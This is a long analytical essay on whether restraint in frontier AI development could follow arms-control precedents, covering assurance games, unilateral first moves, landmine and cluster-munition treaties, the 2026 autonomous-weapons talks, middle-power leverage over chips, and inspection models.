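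In the assurance game, suppose both sides choose at the same time and each thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is at least as good when *p* is 1/2 or more. Two states that both want restraint may still race if each thinks the other's probability of restraint is below 1/2.

A lead makes restraint less risky. If the leader would stay ahead for some time after stopping alone, that outcome might be worth 1.5 to it instead of 1, and the probability it needs falls to 1/3. The extra half point assumes that the rival does not catch up quickly and the leader could start again if it had to.

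Going first helps further if the rival can see the move before choosing. If the leader races, the rival will race too, whichever payoffs it has, and the leader gets 2. If the leader restrains itself, a rival with assurance payoffs will follow and the leader gets 4, while a rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs will race and the leader gets 1. The leader then does at least as well by restraining itself as by racing if it thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that the rival has assurance payoffs. With the lead, a chance of 1/5 is enough. These figures depend on my illustrative payoffs, but in any assurance game the leader needs less trust in the rival to restrain itself when the rival can see its move first than when both choose at the same time.

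### Four first moves in arms control

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Britain had already proposed a ban in a draft convention that July. The Soviet Union at first wanted any treaty to also cover chemical weapons, but it dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

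Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because his advisers doubted their military value and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A ban would also discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Restraint suited the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, so neither game describes its position well.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, as the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. This could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state exploits its rival's restraint, or an assurance game, in which a state holds back only if it believes its rival will too. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were also hiding a programme. If Soviet leaders assumed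 the same, they may have been playing an assurance game but not believed that the United States had given up its weapons. The convention included no inspections that could have corrected them.

Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished its own series. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests, then resumed testing in February 1987.

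The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing had some effect in the United States. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop most American tests for a year, but it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that autumn. Both countries stopped testing in the early 1990s, but by then the Cold War was over and their incentives had changed.

The quickest response to a first move came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two sides took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its share.

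Circumstances made it easier for both governments to act. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that the Soviet state would lose control of its weapons. Many American weapons had also lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Each side probably preferred mutual cuts to keeping its own weapons while the other disarmed, as an assurance game requires.

The most recent case concerns anti-satellite weapons. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments in orbit. The following April the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to make the same promise, and more than thirty states had made it by the end of 2023.

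China and Russia voted against the resolution on destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and India abstained. These three countries and the United States are the only ones that have destroyed satellites in such tests. The United States gave up little by promising not to run them, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite and was free to keep its missiles. The norm spread quickly among states that had nothing to give up, but most of the states whose conduct it was meant to change still have not accepted it.

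In three of the four cases, the leader gave up something it hardly needed. The Soviet halt to testing required the largest sacrifice, and it was the only one of the four moves that no other government matched at the time. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and other examples, such as the American ban on most ozone-damaging aerosols nine years before the 1987 ozone treaty, involve different circumstances. But governments may well go first mainly when they have little to give up. If they do, these cases make first moves look more promising than they would be for frontier AI, where the leader would have to give up a lead it values highly.

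### The case for treating superintelligence as an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar argument, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

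Katzke and Futerman argue from the same assumptions that the winning state faces three dangers. The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent might attack data centres before the project is finished. The rival would have no reason to attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. It might also hold back if it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

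The second danger is losing control of the system. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too fast for others to keep up, which would also leave researchers the least time to make it safe. The third is that whoever controlled the system could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

These dangers don't always make restraint the better choice. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of China building it if the United States holds back. It considers China building it as bad as losing control, so it builds the system. If it were confident that China would also hold back, the 10% risk would be a reason not to build.

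Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice between restraint and racing with a game in which each side gets a payoff of 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. Their table appears to swap the payoffs for racing alone and restraint alone, because it makes restraint the best choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts their text. With the payoffs corrected to 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone, restraint is the better choice if the other side's chance of restraint is more than 1/9. The more dangerous the race, the less trust each side needs, so Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification would be enough.

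The argument depends on governments accepting its account of the dangers. Leaders who expect to keep control of superintelligence, and who doubt that a rival would dare to attack, may prefer winning to a draw. They would then be playing a prisoner's dilemma whatever the true risks are. The game could also differ between the two countries if one government took the risks more seriously than the other.

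This argument also applies to only one of the norms proposed for frontier AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. A less capable system can be profitable and militarily useful without endangering its owner, so a state that develops one alone may well be better off than under mutual restraint. A limit on such systems would be closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

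### How a leader could prove its good intentions

A state could also try to reassure its rivals without slowing down. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained the ability. By "restraint" they mean this promise, not a pause in development. They hope this reassurance would make a rival less likely to start a war to stop the American project.

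They find that many of the usual costly signals would not work. Suppose that the United States would lose 50 in a war, and that an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If spending 30 on some gesture would prevent the war, the restrained government would spend it. The aggressive one would do so even more readily, because it would avoid the war and gain the 100 later. The rival therefore learns nothing from the gesture. Making the gesture more or less expensive does not help, because the aggressive government would be willing to spend at least as much as the restrained one.

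A public promise works differently because the government loses something only if it breaks the promise. With the same numbers, that loss would have to be at least 100. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to its reputation would be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that dominated them.

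They see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, it could keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. But an aggressive state might take the chips back by force, and a loss that looks enormous today could be trivial once powerful AI had made the country much richer. A rival that trusts the current president may still not trust the next one, or may expect the current one to behave differently once he has overwhelming power.

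Patell and Guest think it would be very difficult to reassure a rival that is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. They are more hopeful about the more realistic case, where the rival is unsure. The United States would then only need to lower the rival's fear enough to make war unattractive, and it might do so by combining several weaker measures, such as stricter congressional control over the use of force.

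A pause in development shows restraint better than some other gestures because it delays what an aggressive state wants. It should therefore be a greater sacrifice for an aggressive government than for a restrained one. But a short pause that leaves the lead intact requires little sacrifice from either. A pause becomes more convincing as it reduces the leading state's lead, but that lead is what makes pausing safe.

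### Would a rival use the pause to catch up?

The most common objection to a first move on AI is that the rival would carry on and catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might need about six months to do so. In the assurance game with a lead, the extra half point for restraining alone would last about that long. The United States would still be ahead after a two-month pause, but probably not after a year-long one.

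How much a leading state would lose by pausing also depends on how secure its lead was. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to steal research and trained models, much as Soviet spies stole research from the Manhattan Project. If they are right, the United States would lose part of its lead even if it kept racing, so it would lose less by pausing than the objection suggests. But a rival that had given up hope of winning might see a new chance in a pause and put more money into the race.

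A rival that catches up after the leader stops may have kept working in case the leader's stop was a trick, rather than to exploit it, and may be willing to stop once the two are level. The claim that China would cheat concerns a different case, in which a country promises to stop and then continues in secret.

### Which facts would show which game it is

Mutual racing is the expected result of a prisoner's dilemma, but it also happens in an assurance game when neither side trusts the other, so a race between two states does not show which game they are playing. Official statements are little better as evidence, because a government that hopes to exploit its rival's restraint has a strong incentive to claim that it wants restraint too.

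Observers could learn more from a rival's reaction to a real halt. If the United States openly stopped its largest training runs, they could watch whether China's developers also stopped theirs, and whether China's data centre construction and chip purchases slowed or sped up. They could also watch whether China offered to open its sites to inspection, which a government that intended to keep racing would be reluctant to do. If China took the lead, its behaviour would provide another test, because a state that holds back while ahead, even though this hurts its own companies, probably does prefer a tie to winning. The same tests can be used to judge whether the United States prefers a tie.

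A rival that does not respond may want mutual restraint but doubt that the leader has stopped. The leader can test this by making its halt easier to check and seeing whether the rival's behaviour changes. Something like this happened in 1986, during the Soviet nuclear test moratorium, when private American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, with Moscow's permission, and could confirm that it was quiet. The United States went on testing, so distrust was probably not its main reason for refusing to stop.

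## How norms form without the leading powers

Since 1996, coalitions of smaller states have written treaties banning three kinds of weapons that the United States and Russia would not give up: anti-personnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Supporters hoped that once most of the world had accepted a ban, the states outside it would find the weapon too embarrassing to use. This happened to some extent with landmines, less with cluster munitions, and hardly at all with nuclear weapons.

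### Leaving a forum that works by consensus

Governments usually negotiate limits on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980 that now has 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so any participating state can block one. The convention itself was a compromise that suited the superpowers. In the late 1960s non-aligned states began pressing for bans on certain conventional weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not want to be blamed for making the talks fail, so they took part and helped weaken the result.

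In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a ban. Austria drafted the text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations, where a two-thirds majority could adopt it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay before some obligations took effect. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

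A coalition that leaves a negotiating forum loses the strongest states but controls the text, so it can write a short, complete ban. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states in wartime have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. A complete ban is easier for enemies to coordinate on and helps to stigmatise the weapon. The coalition can also set a low threshold for its treaty to take effect. The landmine treaty needed only 40 ratifications, the cluster munitions treaty 30 and the nuclear weapons ban 50, so no large state could delay them by refusing to join.

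After that, the coalition relies on stigma. Neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty requires formal inspections, although members must be open about destroying their stockpiles. Campaigners do much of the monitoring. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations, publishes a yearly *Landmine Monitor* that names the governments that make or use mines, whether or not they have joined the treaty. Opposition from the great powers may even help the coalition recruit members, because it gives African and Latin American governments, which others tend to treat as followers, a chance to lead.

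### What the states outside the treaties did

| Treaty | Main state sponsors | Who stayed out | What outsiders did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Canada, Austria, Norway, South Africa | United States, Russia, China, India | Open trade almost stopped, some production continued, and Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | The last US maker stopped in 2016, but the United States sent old stocks to Ukraine, and Russia used the weapons widely |
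| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO | They kept their arsenals, and most are modernising or enlarging them |

The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but American policy moved a long way towards its terms. The country stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and making them in 1997, and its forces used almost none for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty cannot have caused the export ban, which came five years earlier, but concern about civilian victims motivated both.

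Because the United States was not a party to the mine ban treaty, each president could change its mine policy without leaving the treaty. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to the Korean peninsula, Donald Trump lifted the limit, and Joe Biden restored it but agreed to supply Ukraine with mines in 2024. The second Trump administration lifted the limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The article also quotes the latest *Landmine Monitor*, which found that American forces may have scattered mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. Images suggest that these were antivehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover, but the same system also carries anti-personnel mines.

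After the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree in November 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, Norway started talks outside the convention, and 107 states adopted a treaty eighteen months later. Larger states were better prepared than they had been for the landmine ban, and *Changing history? Innovation and continuity in contemporary arms control* describes how sceptical governments narrowed the agreements that followed it, with some success. The cluster munitions treaty exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, and its members may fight alongside allies that still use the banned weapons. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker protocol within the CCW that would have permitted cluster munitions made since 1980. About fifty states refused because they thought it would make the weapon respectable again, and in this case the CCW's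 consensus rule helped the supporters of a ban by letting them block the protocol.

American law had long barred exports of cluster munitions that often fail to explode. In 2023 Biden waived this limit and sent older shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ammunition. The stigma against cluster munitions made the decision awkward for him but did not prevent it. Several allies that belonged to the treaty banning them said they disapproved of the weapons but imposed no penalty.

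The nuclear ban has changed even less. A UN conference adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, without the nuclear-armed states. More than seventy states have joined, none of them nuclear-armed. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that restraint began decades before the treaty. The nuclear powers are reluctant to endorse abolition even in a nonbinding text. In October 2026, a UN committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution seeking abolition. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

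Lamberth and Scharre would expect these differences, because they find that arms control succeeds mostly with weapons that are not especially valuable. They mainly compare chemical and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet governments have had much more success in outlawing chemical weapons, which are less useful to them.

### Bower's defence of treaties without great powers

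The political scientist Adam Bower has made the fullest case that treaties without the great powers are worth having. *Norms without the great powers* (Bower, 2015), an article on the landmine ban, examines how states created major treaties without the United States, China, India and Russia. His 2017 book of the same name compares the landmine treaty with the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Bower finds that several states outside the landmine treaty have partly adapted to it and support an eventual complete ban. They also have to respond to expectations that they officially reject. Some of them, however, promote alternative rules that would leave certain uses of mines lawful.

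The International Criminal Court has had less effect than the landmine treaty on the states that stayed out. Bower suggests several reasons, which are hard to separate. The landmine treaty requires a state to give up one weapon, while the court claims the power to try a country's own citizens, including its leaders. The court also depends on governments for money, evidence and arrests, so powerful states can obstruct it more easily than the landmine ban, which can be monitored without any special contribution from them.

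Bower also considers what would have happened if the great powers had taken part, and concludes that going ahead without them did no harm on balance. This is difficult to check. The United States might have joined a landmine treaty with an exception for Korea, and its membership might have been worth the weaker text. But other governments would probably have asked for their own exceptions.

Realists, who explain states' behavior by their power and security interests, have a simpler account of the landmine ban. They say the United States gave up mines where it didn't need them and kept the right to use them in Korea, where it thought it did. Three decades of American restraint fit this explanation about as well as they fit Bower's. Telling the two apart requires looking at states whose need for mines suddenly increased. If the norm matters in its own right, some of those states should still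 forgo mines.

### Withdrawals under threat of war

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested the landmine treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty in 2025 and 2026. They were the first states to leave, and they cited the Russian threat, according to *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report published by Boursorama.

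A member can leave the treaty with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine is at war, so it could not leave and instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. It has since made and used mines, including some that are 3D-printed or dropped from drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

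Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. Finland intends to start producing a million in 2028. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* reports that Lithuania has discussed production with Poland and Ukraine. It also quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, who objects that Poland cited Ukraine's experience without publishing any data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops. If he is right, Poland left the mine-ban treaty out of fear, without having established that it needed the weapon.

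The withdrawals mostly support the realists. They also fit a study that Lamberth and Scharre cite. The political scientist James Morrow examined 48 wars between states and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Russia never joined the treaty, and it has laid more mines in Ukraine than anyone had for decades. Its neighbours concluded that staying in the treaty without Russia was too dangerous.

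But Norway also borders Russia, and it has stayed in the treaty, as have 161 other states. Lebanon joined in 2026 while involved in a conflict, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025. The five states that left gave notice and explained their reasons, although they could have kept secret stocks instead. This suggests that they took the commitment seriously even as they left.

The treaty's troubles do not explain most of the recent rise in casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty.

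### Two early prohibitions

States have sometimes agreed to prohibit a technology before anyone depended on it. In the early 1990s, the United States and China were both developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden had been calling for a ban since the 1980s, the Red Cross had brought together experts on the injuries, and Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes. The US Defense Department opposed a ban until September 1995, when it renounced lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a ban the following month, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser.

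The laser ban is therefore a mixed case. Smaller states and campaigners proposed the norm and argued for it for years, but under the consensus rule they could not get it adopted until the United States changed its policy. That change was also easy to make, since blinding lasers add little to an army that can already shoot enemy soldiers.

The protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but sets no limit on their power. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success so far, and think the wording helped because governments did not have to predict how lasers would develop. An earlier ban on poison gas shows the danger of predicting wrongly. It covered only gas fired in projectiles, so Germany did not technically break it when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in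 1915. A rule about intended use would be harder to write for frontier AI, because developers do not design general-purpose systems for any one task.

The norm against cloning human beings formed after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Within two weeks, President Bill Clinton had barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. UNESCO members declared in November that cloning to produce a child should not be permitted. A European treaty banning it followed in January 1998, and dozens of countries passed laws against it. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one. No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

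The norm against reproductive cloning shows that a norm can spread without a federal law in the leading state. But American governments opposed reproductive cloning throughout, and several US states banned it, so the case isn't evidence that a norm can spread against the leading state's wishes.

Hardly anyone had a reason to resist a ban on reproductive cloning. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, so doctors could object on grounds of safety alone, and most infertile couples had other options. No army wanted clones, and no large company depended on selling them. But governments disagreed over cloning embryos for medical research, which some hoped would lead to valuable treatments. That dispute held up the ban in the US Senate and defeated a proposed UN treaty. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34. If frontier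 AI follows the same pattern, governments will find it easiest to prohibit uses that nobody wants to sell.

### The autonomous weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without anyone having to approve the strike. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and that November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss these weapons. They held three years of informal meetings, then moved the discussions to a formal group of government experts, which began work in 2017.

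By 2018, 26 of the 88 states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons favoured a ban, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed one, and the Russian foreign ministry argued that existing law was sufficient. The parties agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In December 2021 they failed to open treaty negotiations, although 68 states had called for a legal instrument. Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* lists Russia, India and the United States among the opponents. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, urged willing states to start a separate process, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

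The supporters went to the UN General Assembly instead, where a majority can pass a resolution, though not a binding one. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. Support for the emerging norm had grown by October 2026, when 163 states voted in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States had changed its position and voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

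The expert group had meanwhile agreed on possible elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The group made concessions to reach this agreement. At a meeting in September, American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours amending the draft. They removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

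The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed completing negotiations on binding rules within a year, and campaigners also wanted a one-year mandate. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Coyle, who had since joined the organisation, accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

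Russia stopped the conference on its first morning by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, so the parties could not adopt an agenda. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. About 100 states supported binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed that approach.

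The parties reached a compromise on 21 November. The expert group has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties chose a weaker verb. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, A News reports. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one. Any agreement in 2028 will again need consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block it.

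The opponents behaved differently. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept. The same account lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also describes European and NATO members as open to a new protocol. China expressed support for a protocol, or willingness to accept one, a month after abstaining in New York. Its willingness is hard to assess, because China risked nothing by taking that position while Russia and the United States were blocking the result. American delegates mentioned that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had discussed human control over such weapons that same week.

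The 163 votes far exceed the third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. But the countries that voted no or abstained include several of the main developers of these weapons, and some governments that voted yes apparently did not want binding rules. Voting for negotiations commits a state to much less than voting for a finished treaty.

### A treaty outside the convention

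The seven sponsors could now take negotiations outside the forum, as Canada did in 1996. One reason to do so is that the forum has adopted no new restriction on a weapon for thirty years. Its only later protocol, from 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, told The Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in fifteen months.

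The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would still bind many countries that could otherwise buy or sell these weapons, which matters because the weapons are becoming cheap. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Alabama Public Radio that individuals and criminal groups could already buy or even build some of them. If most governments banned manufacture and export, these buyers would at least have fewer suppliers.

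But armies value these weapons much more than they valued blinding lasers. Drones have changed how Russia and Ukraine fight, and a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. After the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, states near Russia may hesitate to renounce a weapon that Russia is free to use. The new mandate also gives cautious governments an excuse to wait until 2028 before joining anything else.

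### Could middle powers start a norm for frontier AI?

Middle powers are states, such as Canada, Norway and Brazil, that have real diplomatic or economic influence but cannot set the rules alone. They have gathered large majorities and written serious texts. When Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries had already backed it. If a similar group defined a minimum standard for testing, it could criticise any government whose developers fell below that standard.

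The main difficulty is that middle powers have little of their own to give up. Many members of the landmine coalition had mines and reduced the problem directly by destroying them, but few middle powers have companies that train frontier systems. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but both companies are well behind the American leaders, and Google owns London-based DeepMind.

The influence of middle powers therefore depends on what American and Chinese developers need from them, starting with customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving people a way to object to the use of their data. The European Union has a much larger market and its own AI law.

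Whether a developer will follow a rule to keep its access to a market depends on what the rule would cost it. Suppose a group of countries accounts for $5 billion of a developer's profits. If their safety tests cost $500 million, the developer will probably run them. If they demand that it abandon a model worth $50 billion worldwide, it will leave their market. Meta took a milder step in 2024, when it declined to release some of its models in the European Union because it considered the rules too unpredictable. Market access is therefore better suited to securing tests and incident reports than to stopping a training run, which a developer can carry out in another country.

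Middle powers have a stronger position in the supply of chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and it relies on German optics. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI processors, South Korean firms make most of the memory used with them, and Japan supplies essential chemicals. If these governments acted together, they could slow frontier development everywhere, including in the United States.

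Chip-producing states have so far mostly used their control over supply in line with American policy. The Netherlands stopped ASML's most advanced machines from going to China in 2019 after American lobbying. Using the same power against American developers would be far riskier. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American components whose export the United States can restrict. A cut in supply would also take time to have much effect, because factories could keep using the machines they own, at least until they needed parts and servicing. Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty when they decided it endangered their security, and chip-producing states would have a similar reason to leave a coalition that put their alliance with the United States at risk.

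Data centres give their host countries some power as well. A country could license large ones on condition that the operator reports big training runs and admits inspectors. The United Arab Emirates, where American companies are helping to build one of the world's largest sites, could in principle do this. But it needs American export licences for the chips, and a developer that disliked the conditions could build elsewhere. The conditions would have little effect unless most of the countries with enough electricity, land and chips imposed them, and the United States has more data centre capacity than any other country.

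Middle powers could establish some of the norms proposed for frontier AI among themselves, such as incident reporting and tests before release, and then require developers to comply as a condition of access. A limit on training is more like the International Criminal Court than the landmine ban, because it interferes with something governments value highly and cannot work without the cooperation of the most powerful states. A coalition could still draft such a limit and work out how to verify it, in case those states change their minds. Sweden and the Red Cross had spent years preparing the case against blinding lasers, which helps explain how governments adopted a ban only six weeks after the United States changed its policy.

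## How rival powers agree on limits together

Rival powers can also accept a limit together, so that neither has to restrain itself alone and the limit covers the states that matter most. The United States and the Soviet Union did this several times during the Cold War, although they tried far more often than they succeeded. They agreed most easily to limit things that each could already observe from outside the other's territory.

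### The conditions for arms control

Lamberth and Scharre judge a proposed limit by how much states want it and whether they could make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of upsetting the balance of power. A limit can work only if states agree on exactly what it covers, can obey it themselves, and can check that others do. It also helps if only a few governments need to join.

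A state can break a limit it intends to keep. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. A government whose developers lost control of an AI agent could similarly break an agreement without meaning to.

Arms control was easier during the Cold War because two governments could settle most questions about strategic weapons, and other states then found it easier to follow. An agreement's legal form seems to matter much less than the fear that others will respond to a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre also find that states often base limits on what they can observe, even when their main concern is something else. For example, several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, whatever warheads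 they carried, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

States rarely agree to limit arms, even though avoiding an arms race would save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn other things, such as how well a base is defended. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, incomplete because inspections could remove that fear.

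In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could build a weapon and the other monitors whether it does. The first state gets better terms in their disputes as long as it does not arm, and loses them if the other catches it cheating. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating would leave the first state worse off. They call this the transparency requirement.

Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 a year, has a one in ten chance of success each year, and would be worth 120 if it succeeded. A year of cheating then brings an expected gain of 11. But the cheater would lose the agreement, worth 20 to it, if the programme succeeded, because it could not then hide the weapon, or if monitors discovered the programme first. With a detection chance of *d*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*). This reaches 11 when *d* is 1/2, so monitors must catch at least half of all attempts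 to deter cheating. If the weapon were worth only 60, a chance of 1/6 would be enough.

If spies and satellites can reveal enough to detect cheating, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which inspectors learn enough to do this, but not so much that their government would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

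In the example, suppose inspections become dangerous to the inspected state once they are thorough enough to catch 70% of cheating. Any detection rate between 50% and 70% then suits both states. If inspections become dangerous at 40%, no rate is acceptable to both, and the two states go on arming even though both would prefer an agreement.

The model also implies that if inspections exposed no military secrets, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would reveal cheating as soon as it began, so the monitoring state would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement, and both states would save the cost of the weapons.

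Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships, which took years to build and were impossible to hide, but never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s Iraq gave up its banned weapons programmes, intending to restart them after sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and had placed spies in the inspection teams. The Iraqi office that had hidden the weapons also handled Saddam's personal security. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had banned weapons.

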